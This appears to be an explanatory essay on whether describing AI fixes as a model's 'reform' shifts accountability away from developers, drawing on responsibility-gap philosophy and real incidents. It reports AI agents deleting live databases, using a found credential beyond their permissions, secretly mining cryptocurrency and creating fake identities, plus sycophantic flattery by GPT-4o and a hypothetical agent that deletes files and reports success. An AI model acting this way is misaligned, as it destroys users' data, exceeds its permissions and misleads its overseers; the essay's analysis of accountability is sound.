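# Does describing AI fixes as reform of the model shift responsibility away from developers?

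## What a fix to a model changes, and two ways to describe it

When an AI system causes harm, the company behind it usually announces a fix. The company can say either that the model misbehaved and has since learned better, or that it shipped a faulty product and has repaired it. Critics of the first description say it holds the model responsible when the company should be. Defenders answer that models do pick up stable tendencies in training, and that engineers have to name a tendency before they can change it.

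A model is essentially a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the system turns inputs into useful outputs. The developer trains the model, the deployer uses it in a service, and the user gives it instructions. The developer and deployer are often the same company. An agent is a model that someone has connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, edit files or send messages. An agent's error can therefore erase a database before anyone has read the output, while a chatbot's error stays on the screen until a person acts on it.

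### What a company can change after an incident

Further training is the most direct fix, and the only one that alters what the model has learned. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one common method. Engineers give the model a prompt, rate its responses using a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Over many rounds, this produces learned dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations.

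Every other fix leaves the model itself unchanged. A company can replace the current version with an earlier one, without changing the numbers that make up either. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. It can add an output filter, a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks some of it. It can take a tool away from an agent or narrow the tool's permissions. It can have people or software watch the agent's actions, ready to stop them. It can also change its own procedures, such as which tests it runs before a release and who has the power to halt one.

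OpenAI used several of these fixes within days in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished rolling out the update on a Friday. Late Sunday night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques and add more guardrails.

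In its later, fuller account, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had helped weaken the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had also found the model's behaviour slightly off, and the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, but the company launched the model because the measured results looked good. OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and committed to letting behaviour problems block future launches. The incident therefore had one cause in the model's training and another in the company's decision to launch, and each needed its own fix.

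In other cases, the announced fix does not change the model. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change the code. With these safeguards, a model with the same dispositions would do less harm.

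### Causing harm, deserving blame, paying, preventing

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning he had a duty to protect them. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it.

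In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted Hart's scheme into four senses of responsibility. The broadest is causal responsibility, which any actor or event, including software or a storm, can have by being *a* cause of the outcome. They suggest testing for it by asking whether the actor or event was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome.

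An actor is morally responsible only if they could have chosen otherwise and foreseen the consequences, and they deserve blame only if they fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In negligence, which common-law countries rely on heavily, the claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the duty's scope. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position. It concerns future conduct and includes the duty to prevent a recurrence.

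Under this scheme, an AI system can only be a cause and have tasks. No legal system treats one as a legal person. Porter and colleagues also assume that AI systems are "non-voluntary actors", unable to choose not to act as they do, and that they therefore have no moral duties and deserve no blame. They don't set out to prove this, though they describe the conclusion as the dominant one among philosophers. In keeping with this assumption, they put an asterisk after "decision" and "action" whenever they mean a machine's output.

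They treat causation as necessary for blame and liability, but never sufficient for either. In law, though, an employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical AI systems, notes that such vicarious responsibility doesn't require the responsible party to have helped cause the harm.

Accident investigators have long separated prevention from blame. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for air accidents, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. British accident regulations, under the heading *Objective of a safety investigation*, set the same aim but allow investigators to apportion blame as far as prevention requires it. This exception matters for AI because sometimes nobody can explain how to prevent another failure without identifying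 who was responsible for preventing it.

A deletion in April 2026 shows how much the four can differ. PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude. The agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted by a company called Railway. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a credential on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. It sent its request by a route on which Railway carried out deletions at once, whereas customers who used the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. The credential, the instant deletion and the agent's request were each a cause, because the database would have survived that day if any one of them had been missing.

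Railway restored the data and took most of the preventive action, extending the 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part. PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's "deranged" decision-making, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). Contractual duties generally run only between the parties to a contract, so a rental firm seeking compensation for lost bookings would presumably have turned first to PocketOS, which could change neither the model nor Railway's rules on deletion.

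### One deletion, two statements

Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like properties, such as intentions, emotions or agency, to things that are not human. Grammar can encourage it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that a verb assigns a role to its subject, so "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker who means something. They accept mentalistic words as shorthand, as long as the writer makes clear how far they apply.

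Agentive language presents the AI system as the doer of an action, as in "the agent deleted the files". That sentence may be accurate as a claim about causes. Reform language is a kind of agentive language that describes a fix as correcting a model's character, values or conduct, with words such as "rehabilitated" or "learned its lesson". Repair language describes a fix as correcting a defect in a product or process, with words such as "recalled", "patched" or "misconfigured".

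A hypothetical example illustrates both. A customer asks a coding agent to get a program to pass its tests. The disk is full, so the agent deletes a folder of the customer's files to make room, runs the tests and reports success. The developer, which also runs the service, had let the agent delete anything the customer could, and it kept no copies. During training, it had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks but had not penalised it for destroying data in the process. Its testers had seen two similar deletions before launch, but a manager had approved the release anyway. After the customer complains, the developer trains the model further on examples in which the right response is to stop and ask, and restricts the agent's deletions to a working folder.

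In reform language, the company's statement might run:

> Our agent let a customer down on Tuesday. In its eagerness to finish a task, it deleted files it should have left alone. It has learned from this mistake. It now respects customers' data and asks before removing anything.

In repair language:

> On Tuesday a fault in our coding product's permission settings led to the loss of a customer's files. We have patched the fault, and the product can no longer delete anything outside its working folder.

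Neither statement contains a falsehood about the deletion itself. They differ in what they leave out.

| Fact or decision | Reform statement | Repair statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model tended to clear obstacles at the expense of data | Included, as a trait of character | Left out |
| The company trained the model further | Implied, with no mention of who did the training | Left out |
| The agent had permission to delete the customer's files | Left out | Included, as a "fault" |
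| The company narrowed that permission | Left out | Included |
| Somebody at the company chose the original permission | Left out | Left out |
| Training rewarded finished tasks and ignored lost data | Left out | Left out |
| Testers saw the problem and a manager approved the release | Left out | Left out |
| The company kept no copies, and someone must bear the loss | Left out | Left out |

A customer who reads only the reform statement has no reason to ask why a coding tool needed the power to delete so much, while one who reads only the repair statement has no reason to ask what the same model would do if another company connected it to a payroll system, where the new limit on folders does not apply. Both statements also leave out half the table. The phrase "fault in the permission settings" doesn't identify the person who chose the settings any more than "eagerness" does, so this example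 doesn't support repair language's reputation for candour.

The wording also has to match the fix. If the company had only narrowed the model's permissions, "it has learned" would be untrue, because the model itself would not have changed. If the company trained the model further, "patched" could suggest that the behaviour is gone, but training makes a behaviour less likely and seldom guarantees its removal.

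Real statements tend to mix the two vocabularies. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", under a title in which the AI "wants" to destroy a database, and then listed changes that were almost all to the product. In the Replit case, the agentive wording came from the agent's own output, which described the deletion as "a catastrophic failure on my part", while Masad wrote that such a thing "should never be possible". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, combined the two vocabularies when he called the GPT-4o episode an "AI personality bug".

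Unmixed reform language has also appeared in print. In June 2025 *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline announcing that OpenAI "can rehabilitate" AI models that develop a "bad boy persona". The magazine chose the verb. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which presented the research behind the headline, used "re-align" for undoing the effects of harmful training with a little more training. "Bad boy persona" does come from OpenAI's post, where it describes a role that one model had taken on in its written reasoning. The headline shows that journalists use reform language about AI fixes, but it is not evidence that OpenAI chose the word to excuse itself. In this case OpenAI had no customer to excuse itself to, because its researchers had produced the bad behaviour on purpose.

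### The question at issue

The dispute is over whether describing a fix as reform of the model shifts accountability away from the developer. Accountability here means having to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. The wording may not have this effect. People say that a car left the road without forgetting the driver, and they may read "our agent made a mistake" the same way. Experiments can test whether they do, and where any blame shifted from the company goes.

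The answer also depends on what models are like. If learned dispositions are real and carry over from one situation to another, a company that speaks only of settings and patches is withholding information about a hazard from its customers. If they are mostly a manner of speaking, the critics' case is much easier to make. A developer may argue that it could not have foreseen what its system would learn. The strength of that defence depends on how much control a developer keeps over a system that learns, and on whether a court would accept it. The record of what companies wrote and did after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 is also relevant. The practical test for either vocabulary is whether the people able to prevent a repeat can still tell from the description of the fix that doing so is their job.

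## The case that reform language hides the developer

To call someone rehabilitated is to imply that they did something wrong beforehand, and the critics' case against reform language begins with that implication. No single critic sets the case out in full, because its parts come from several writers over thirty years. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A company that describes a fix as reform implies that there was an offender.
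2. In the company's statement, the offender is the model.
3. Readers blame the offender, and once they have one culprit they look less hard for another.
4. They see the company as the reformer and give it credit for the cure.
5. Yet the company made the model, ran it, judged its conduct and certified its improvement.

The model therefore gets the blame and the company gets the credit, even though only the company can pay compensation, bear a penalty or set the model's permissions.

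Reform language implies that the model is an offender, and denying that it has reformed leaves this implication in place. Linguists call such an implication a presupposition. A sceptic who replies that the model *hasn't* learned its lesson still accepts that it had a lesson to learn. Both sides can then argue about whether the model has improved without mentioning the manager who approved its release.

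The critics claim that readers who blame the model look no further, and that readers see the company as a reformer. Both claims are empirical, and both could be wrong even if the critics are right about what "rehabilitated" means. Whether the company controls the model is also a factual question, but it has to be settled case by case, from contracts, settings and release records. The critics also make the moral assumption, as Porter and colleagues do, that a model cannot deserve blame. If it could, blaming it might be fair, but that would hardly excuse the company.

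### The computer as scapegoat

The premise that readers look at the model instead of its developer goes back to a 1996 essay by Helen Nissenbaum, who described four barriers to accountability for harm done by computers. So many people build a system that nobody can tell whose error caused the harm. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. Software companies keep ownership rights but disclaim liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised the list for machine learning.

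Nissenbaum argued that people make computers scapegoats because computers have taken over tasks that people used to do and be blamed for. Once people have found one explanation for an injury, she wrote, they tend to underestimate "the further role and responsibility of human agents". She took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people deserve blame for harm they caused by acting faultily. A computer can cause harm but cannot be at fault for it. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which does the damage without intending anything.

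The comparison to a bullet works better for intention than for control. A shooter can roughly control where a bullet goes, but a developer cannot predict everything a trained model will do. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be held responsible for behavior the developer could not predict.

Machine learning has created new ways to blame the system, according to Cooper and colleagues. Developers and commentators call these systems intelligent, which suggests that the systems could be at fault. Developers can also point to a known error rate. If a program for detecting tumours is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised, they can treat each missed tumour as part of the expected 6% and ignore the people who decided that 6% was acceptable. Or they can blame chance, since changing the order of the training examples can alter how well such a program performs. Of these excuses,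 only the first depends on describing the system as an agent.

Blame can shift away from developers without anyone lying. People harmed by a system sometimes blame it because they cannot find out who else to blame. An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) described an outcry in the UK over an algorithm that had affected students. People complained that the algorithm "got it wrong", but the editorial writer thought it had almost certainly done what its makers specified.

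### Maker, keeper and judge

One company may train an AI model, set its permissions, investigate what it did after an incident, choose the tests for improvement and announce that the model has passed. When a court sends a burglar on a rehabilitation programme, by contrast, the judge, the probation officer and the members of the parole board are usually different people. The separation is imperfect, since they may all work for the same state, but the board can disbelieve a favourable report, the burglar can appeal, and the board did not create the person it is assessing.

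The political scientist Mark Bovens, as Cooper and colleagues report, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself. The forum, which might be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist, can question the actor, judge it and perhaps have it sanctioned. A reform statement casts the model as the actor and the company as the forum, which leaves no one in the role of questioning the company.

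OpenAI's sycophantic update shows why outsiders might want someone independent of the developer to judge a model. The people who weighed the testers' doubts worked for the company that wanted to launch the model, and any later assurance that the model was now fine would have come from the same company.

A company can hold all these roles without being hidden, though. When a dog bites a child, the neighbours go to the owner, who may have bred the dog, trained it and vouched for it. If he tells them that it has since been to obedience classes, they don't forget whose dog it is. Holding all the roles makes a company *more* answerable as long as readers remember its part, but the critics expect them to forget it.

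### Laundering a decision through a model

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a way of escaping blame without an outright lie. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of the people who teach it. She has the authority to do it herself, but she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone. When people protest, she says the committee decided.

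They call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering, which mixes illicit cash with legitimate income, and give five conditions for it. The table applies these conditions to the hypothetical reform statement about the deleted files.

| Condition for agency laundering | The deleted files |
|---|---|
| The company is morally responsible for some domain | It runs the service and owes customers care over their files |
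| It ensures that something else has a causal part in that domain | It gave the agent the power to delete |
| It ascribes morally relevant qualities to what that thing does | Eagerness before the fix, respect for data after it |
| By these means it obscures the extent of its own causal part | It leaves out the broad permission, the one-sided rewards and the approved release |
| It therefore fails to account adequately for what happened | Customers never learn why anyone made those choices |

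The match is close but not perfect. Rubel and colleagues' examples of morally relevant qualities are relevance, neutrality and reliability, all credentials that make a committee or an algorithm look fit to decide. The claim that the model "now respects customers' data" is also a credential, but "eagerness" is not. So the definition fits what the company says about its model's future better than what it says about the past. If the agent deletes something else next month, customers who believed the announcement may feel let down again by the agent rather than by the company that vouched for it.

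The most important condition is that the company obscures its part by means of the delegate and the qualities it ascribes to that delegate. Omission by itself isn't laundering. The repair statement in the same example also left out the company's earlier decisions, but it named no agent that could obscure them. A company can also talk about its model's behaviour without meeting the condition. OpenAI's fuller account of the sycophancy episode described the model's behaviour and admitted the company's own decisions, which gave customers the account that a company withholds through laundering.

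A developer also may not know what its model will do, whereas the chair knew how her committee would vote. Rubel and colleagues allow for this by making access to the relevant information a condition of moral responsibility. In the example, testers had seen two similar deletions, so the company had that access. The charge of laundering is harder to sustain when a failure is a real surprise.

Their account of responsibility also suggests why reform language suits machines so badly. They argue that being responsible for something means owing other people one's reasons for it. Resentment and admiration belong to relationships in which people can demand such reasons from one another. If an autopilot steers a ship to safety, the passengers may be impressed, but it would make no sense to admire the autopilot as they would a captain. Forgiving a retrained model seems to be the same mistake.

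### The crumple zone is a person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Calling the model in a reform statement the company's "moral crumple zone" would reverse Elish's argument, because the technology would be absorbing blame for the people behind it.

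One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots, and the computer no longer blocked manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Because of the controls' design, his colleague could not feel what he was doing. When the nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, the stall warning stopped. It sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

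French investigators found a combination of causes, including how the plane's systems gave feedback to the crew, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. A CNN report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that the certification rules also put the focus on the pilots, because an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot met that standard, so only the pilots could be said to have malfunctioned.

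In Elish's cases, a person takes the blame and the technology appears faultless. But a company that announces the reform of its model has conceded that the technology was at fault. Calling the model a crumple zone therefore reverses her case and overlooks the people she was worried about.

Part of her argument still holds after the reversal. The pilots and the model were both at the end of a long chain, close to the harm and easy to see, and both acted within limits that other people had set. Blame can fall on a person or a program in that position. Her concern for operators may be even more pressing when a company blames its model. A model can't pay compensation, resign or lose a licence, so an injured party who wants any of these has to find a human, and the nearest one may be the customer who clicked "approve".

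Critics tend to overlook that this reversal also harms the developer. A crumple zone protects the product's reputation, whereas a developer that calls its model an offender damages its own product's reputation. It can recover some of the loss by adding that the model has reformed. A deployer that bought the model from someone else loses much less by blaming it, and may have more reason to do so.

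Elish also describes a case in which the press did blame the computer. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, but the manufacturer still faced numerous lawsuits over the harm to patients. She notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. Blaming a computer evidently doesn't always protect the company that made it, at least when someone investigates before the headlines appear.

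### "Going rogue"

The complaint took a new form in the summer of 2026, after reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organisations during tests. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column in Fortune, Ahmed (2026) objected to the title phrase and to saying that models "escape" or "hallucinate". He called such language convenient for the companies, arguing that if the public believes agents act autonomously, it loses sight of human responsibility for building them. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr similarly argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool built by people with interests of their own.

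Ahmed drew support from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who thought the phrase made the problem of controlling AI even harder. In the Anthropic case, Seth told the BBC, the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That can be true of the goal, but someone who tells an agent to finish a task has not told it to create fake identities, even if nothing prevents it from doing so. Taken literally, Seth's remark would shift the blame to whoever typed the instruction, who may be a user with no control over the agent's limits.

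Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes the 1983 film *WarGames* as his example in *The ‘War Games’ problem*, first published in The Conversation. He argues that the mistake is to give an AI agent a goal without controlling what it can and can't do, and says computer scientists have long understood this. His argument places the failure with whoever should have set the limits, even if some of the agent's steps didn't come from a human instruction, and it makes surprise a poor excuse. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* likewise locates the danger in systems that do what people ask "at scale and without mercy", and gives the example of trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash.

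Ahmed's other source fits his argument less well. He borrowed the phrase "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. Earlier in the year, at a trade congress in Barcelona, she had described a "shell game" in which responsibility might lie with the designer, the deployer, the business client or the end user, and everyone could say that they didn't know yet. All four are people or companies, so they could shift responsibility among themselves without using verbs that treat the model as an agent.

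Ahmed also doesn't quote anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI using the word "rogue". The passage in his column that most strongly presents AI as the actor comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which reported that some agents had "engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity". He shows that such language is common and explains why companies might welcome it, but he doesn't show that they were its source.

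### Two replies

Defenders of agentive language can answer that a statement may name both the model and the company. "The agent deleted the files because we let it delete anything and rewarded it only for finishing" describes what the agent did and admits the company's part in it. Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" also allows for both. Such a tool pursues goals with some autonomy, but people still set its objectives, its constraints and the conditions in which it runs. On this definition, it can act without being morally responsible.

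Alarm about rogue AI can even be part of a demand for accountability. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) wrote that an agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, wording that clearly presents the AI as a deliberate actor. He then complained that nobody had explained the incident and that no law required disclosure.

Critics answer that readers have limited attention. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) cites research finding that, in climate debates, stories about individual responsibility often crowded out stories about systems. If the same holds for AI, a vivid account of a delinquent agent could draw attention away from the paragraph about permissions below it. This is an extrapolation, since the climate research concerned human consumers, not machines.

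Reform language is also harder to fit into a full account of who did what than plain agentive language. "The agent has learned its lesson, and so have we" names both parties, but it presents the company as learning alongside the agent, even though the company trained it.

A second reply is that a company can shift blame without describing the model as an agent. Nissenbaum's barriers include "bugs", a word from the repair vocabulary. Developers could treat bugs as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company could also alternate between excuses. If an injured person won't accept that the system performed within its expected error rate, the company can call the individual case a bug. If that fails too, it can go back to saying that the system met its specification.

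Companies can also shift responsibility to the user. Cooper and colleagues say this happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, where accusations of misuse obscured questions about the design. Maitra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a US Senate hearing that the company wanted to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". That wording places responsibility on users without humanising the product. Maitra and colleagues expect that under present arrangements users would often be blamed for misuse that better guardrails might have prevented.

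A company that gave up reform language could still avoid blame in other ways. Reform language might make this easier, but Masley challenges that view in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, arguing that the public can identify and pressure a large corporation far more easily than it can the anonymous people who do harm online. OpenAI can face widespread condemnation each time another ChatGPT user comes to harm, and Masley thinks hiding behind a computer is generally very hard.

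He may be right about a famous company with its name on the product. But the PocketOS deletion involved four companies, and a driver who lost a booking might not have heard of any of them. A phrase like "the agent went rogue" could do more to hide an unknown supplier than one the public already suspects. Neither Masley's examples nor the Therac-25 lawsuits can isolate the effect of wording, though, because none of them involved two groups of readers who got the same facts in different words.

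## Whether learning systems leave harm that no one answers for

Some philosophers argue that a machine that learns can do harm for which nobody deserves blame, however the company describes it. Critics of reform language assume instead that when a company blames its model, somebody at the company deserves the blame. If the philosophers are right, a developer that says "we could not have known" may be telling the truth, and reform language would hide less than the critics suppose.

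### Control over a machine that learns

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began with an ordinary rule about machines. While a machine works as its manual says, its operator answers for what it does. If it departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame goes to its maker. In both cases it goes to whoever had control. Matthias argued that learning machines break this rule:

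1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and have a real choice between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, in response to surroundings its maker has never seen.
3. The maker therefore cannot predict or prevent what the machine does in a particular situation.
4. The operator cannot do so either, because the machine acts without waiting for a command.
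5. So nobody has enough control to take the blame. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it can't predict what the elevators will do for a particular passenger on a particular afternoon. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

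Matthias distinguished such errors from ordinary defects because a system that learns by trial and error has to make them, and its maker has to permit them. If the system is a neural network, it also contains no list of what it has learned, so the maker can only infer this from tests.

The argument fits the elevator better than it fits a modern language model. The numbers inside a released model usually stay the same until the developer changes them, so the developer can test the same model its customers will use. But it can't read what the model has learned directly from those numbers, or try every instruction and file that an agent will encounter. Matthias's point about foresight is therefore a good one, but his point about control is weaker because the developer can retrain the model, withdraw it or limit what the agent can access.

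### Foreseeing a kind of failure

A landlord who leaves a stair rail loose doesn't know which tenant will fall, or when, but he knows that somebody may, so his ignorance of the details doesn't excuse him. Similarly, the elevator's maker could not have predicted that this executive would miss this meeting, but anyone who designs a system to reduce the average wait can foresee that a few passengers may wait a very long time. A simple timer, separate from the part that learns, could send a car to anyone who had waited five minutes.

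Matthias noticed the distinction but set it aside. In one footnote, he granted that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators of this type without a proper warning, but called this "a different point". In another, he dismissed statistical foresight because knowing how 97% of elevators perform is no guarantee against error. That is true, but we blame people for carelessness when they knew enough to take a precaution, even if they could not have guaranteed a good result.

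In Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, the developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and took less care to avoid false alarms. They couldn't know which healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but they had decided that false alarms would be the more common error. Matthias thought they had done their best, and he may be right, but someone could still ask them to defend that decision.

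Several critics of the gap use this distinction or a similar one. Köhler and colleagues hold that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps, according to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract on how people assign blame for AI. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the real question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. Daniel Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not created a gap, which puts him at odds both with writers who want to halt AI because of it and with those who want to bridge it.

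Marc Champagne defends the idea of a responsibility gap in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). He argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent does, so if such a robot spontaneously murdered people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. He reserves the word "autonomous" for machines with something like free will, and says that nobody has built one yet. A machine doesn't qualify if its manufacturer had some provable input into what it did. By that standard, GPT-4o's flattery leaves no gap, since OpenAI traced it partly to a reward signal it had added.

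Reform language fits poorly with this defence. A company that announces its model has learned better is claiming to have changed how the model behaves, so it can't also maintain that the model's conduct has nothing to do with who built it. It can still say it didn't foresee this particular failure, which is closer to Matthias's argument than to Champagne's.

### After the first incident

A developer can say this more convincingly the first time a failure occurs than the second. In the earlier example, a coding agent deleted a customer's files to free up space. Suppose the testers had noticed nothing before launch. Once the customer complains, the developer knows that its agent may destroy data that stands in the way of a task, even if it can't predict who will lose which files next. It can restrict deletions, keep copies, warn customers or withdraw the agent, so it now has the knowledge and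 the choice that Matthias required, at least for this kind of failure.

How much a developer should have expected depends on how broadly we describe the failure. If the description is as broad as "agents sometimes do unwanted things", every failure counts as foreseen, but if it is as narrow as "the agent deletes a folder when the disk fills up during a test", hardly any failure counts as a repeat. A workable test is whether a reasonable precaution against the first incident would have prevented the second. A limit on deletions, for example, would also have stopped the agent from erasing a database a month later, but not from emailing a confidential file to a stranger, which the developer might still say it had no reason to expect.

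One company's incident can also warn others. When PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, the deletion at Replit had been public for about nine months. A company that connected agents to live databases could hardly call this kind of failure unforeseeable, although the earlier case doesn't settle which of the four companies involved should have acted on the warning.

A developer isn't always to blame when an agent repeats a harmful mistake. Even if the developer retrains the model, restricts its permissions and tests both changes, a rare deletion may still occur, and the developer may have done all that anyone could reasonably ask. Blame is easier to justify if the developer only retrained the model, left the permissions as they were and announced that the agent had learned its lesson, because the developer then relied on a fix that it knew could fail.

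Accepting surprise as an excuse is also dangerous because developers that run fewer tests will be genuinely surprised more often. Whether it excuses them should therefore depend on what reasonable testing would have found, as well as on what they knew.

### Someone to punish

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), identified a different gap, which concerns punishment. He thought compensation fairly easy to arrange, since an injured person can be paid by an insurance fund or by a company under strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault. Punishment is harder because, on the retributive view, only someone who deserves it should be punished.

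Danaher cites evidence that people in all societies punish wrongdoers, even when it leaves them worse off, and that they match the penalty to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots do more work, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. The robot lacks the mental capacities that culpability requires. Its makers did not intend the harm, and if they could not reasonably have expected it, they were not reckless or grossly negligent either. If a large team built the robot, each member bears only a little of any remaining blame. People will want to punish someone but find no fitting target, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

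Danaher considers the reply that it is reckless to build *any* autonomous machine that might do harm. He rejects it as unfair, since we don't treat the makers of other useful devices this way. That seems right for a developer that knows only that something might go wrong. The defence is much weaker for a developer that has seen its agent delete customers' files and changed nothing, because ignoring a known danger is close to what recklessness means. Danaher also holds that retributive blame requires more than ordinary negligence, so a developer could escape punishment on his view and still deserve criticism.

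People might also satisfy the desire to punish by attacking the machine. Danaher gives the example of Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher thinks that people who did this to a robot would be tricking themselves, and he warns that manufacturers could exploit the habit. Research he cites found that people blamed robots more when they looked more human and explained less of what they were doing. A company could design its robots this way to avoid blame it deserved. Danaher was writing about robots, but a press release that gives a language model a character would be a much cheaper way to try the same thing.

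The scapegoat could also be human. Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. A public that badly wants a culprit might treat a programmer similarly. Danaher also fears that people will lose trust in the law if it can't give them anyone to punish.

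*In the loop, out of sync* offers some evidence that people do find humans to blame, and that how much they blame them depends on how the system was designed. In one of its experiments, 520 people read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. They put more blame on both the IT staff who had designed the system and the board that had commissioned it when the system did not reliably respond to the reasons its users would consider decisive and no one who understood it stood behind its behaviour. The effects were modest, accounting for about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, and ratings of the AI system itself did not change significantly. Danaher could answer that these people had found a target without showing that it was a fitting one, but a system's bad design is a better reason to blame its designers than a wish to see somebody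 suffer.

It is also debatable whether anyone should want to fill the retribution gap. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to weaken the authority of the intuitions behind the gap by explaining where they come from. Danaher had already noticed that the gap gives opponents of retribution an opportunity, because a public with no culprit to pursue might listen to people who care more about reducing harm.

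### Whether a gap would be a problem

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but asks why they should worry us. As Champagne quotes him, he holds that gaps can plausibly arise only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. Careless developers would still be blameworthy, so they would still have a reason to take care. This addresses the usual worry that people who escape responsibility have no reason to be careful.

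Champagne finds this position incoherent. He argues that the term "responsibility gap" implies that something is wrong, just as "calamity" does, so it makes no sense to speak of one that bothers nobody. This argument relies heavily on the word "gap", and Matthias's paper describes a case with no such implication. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, and he doesn't treat this as a threat to morality. Champagne needs to explain why having nobody to blame would be worse if the vehicle had steered itself into the same hole.

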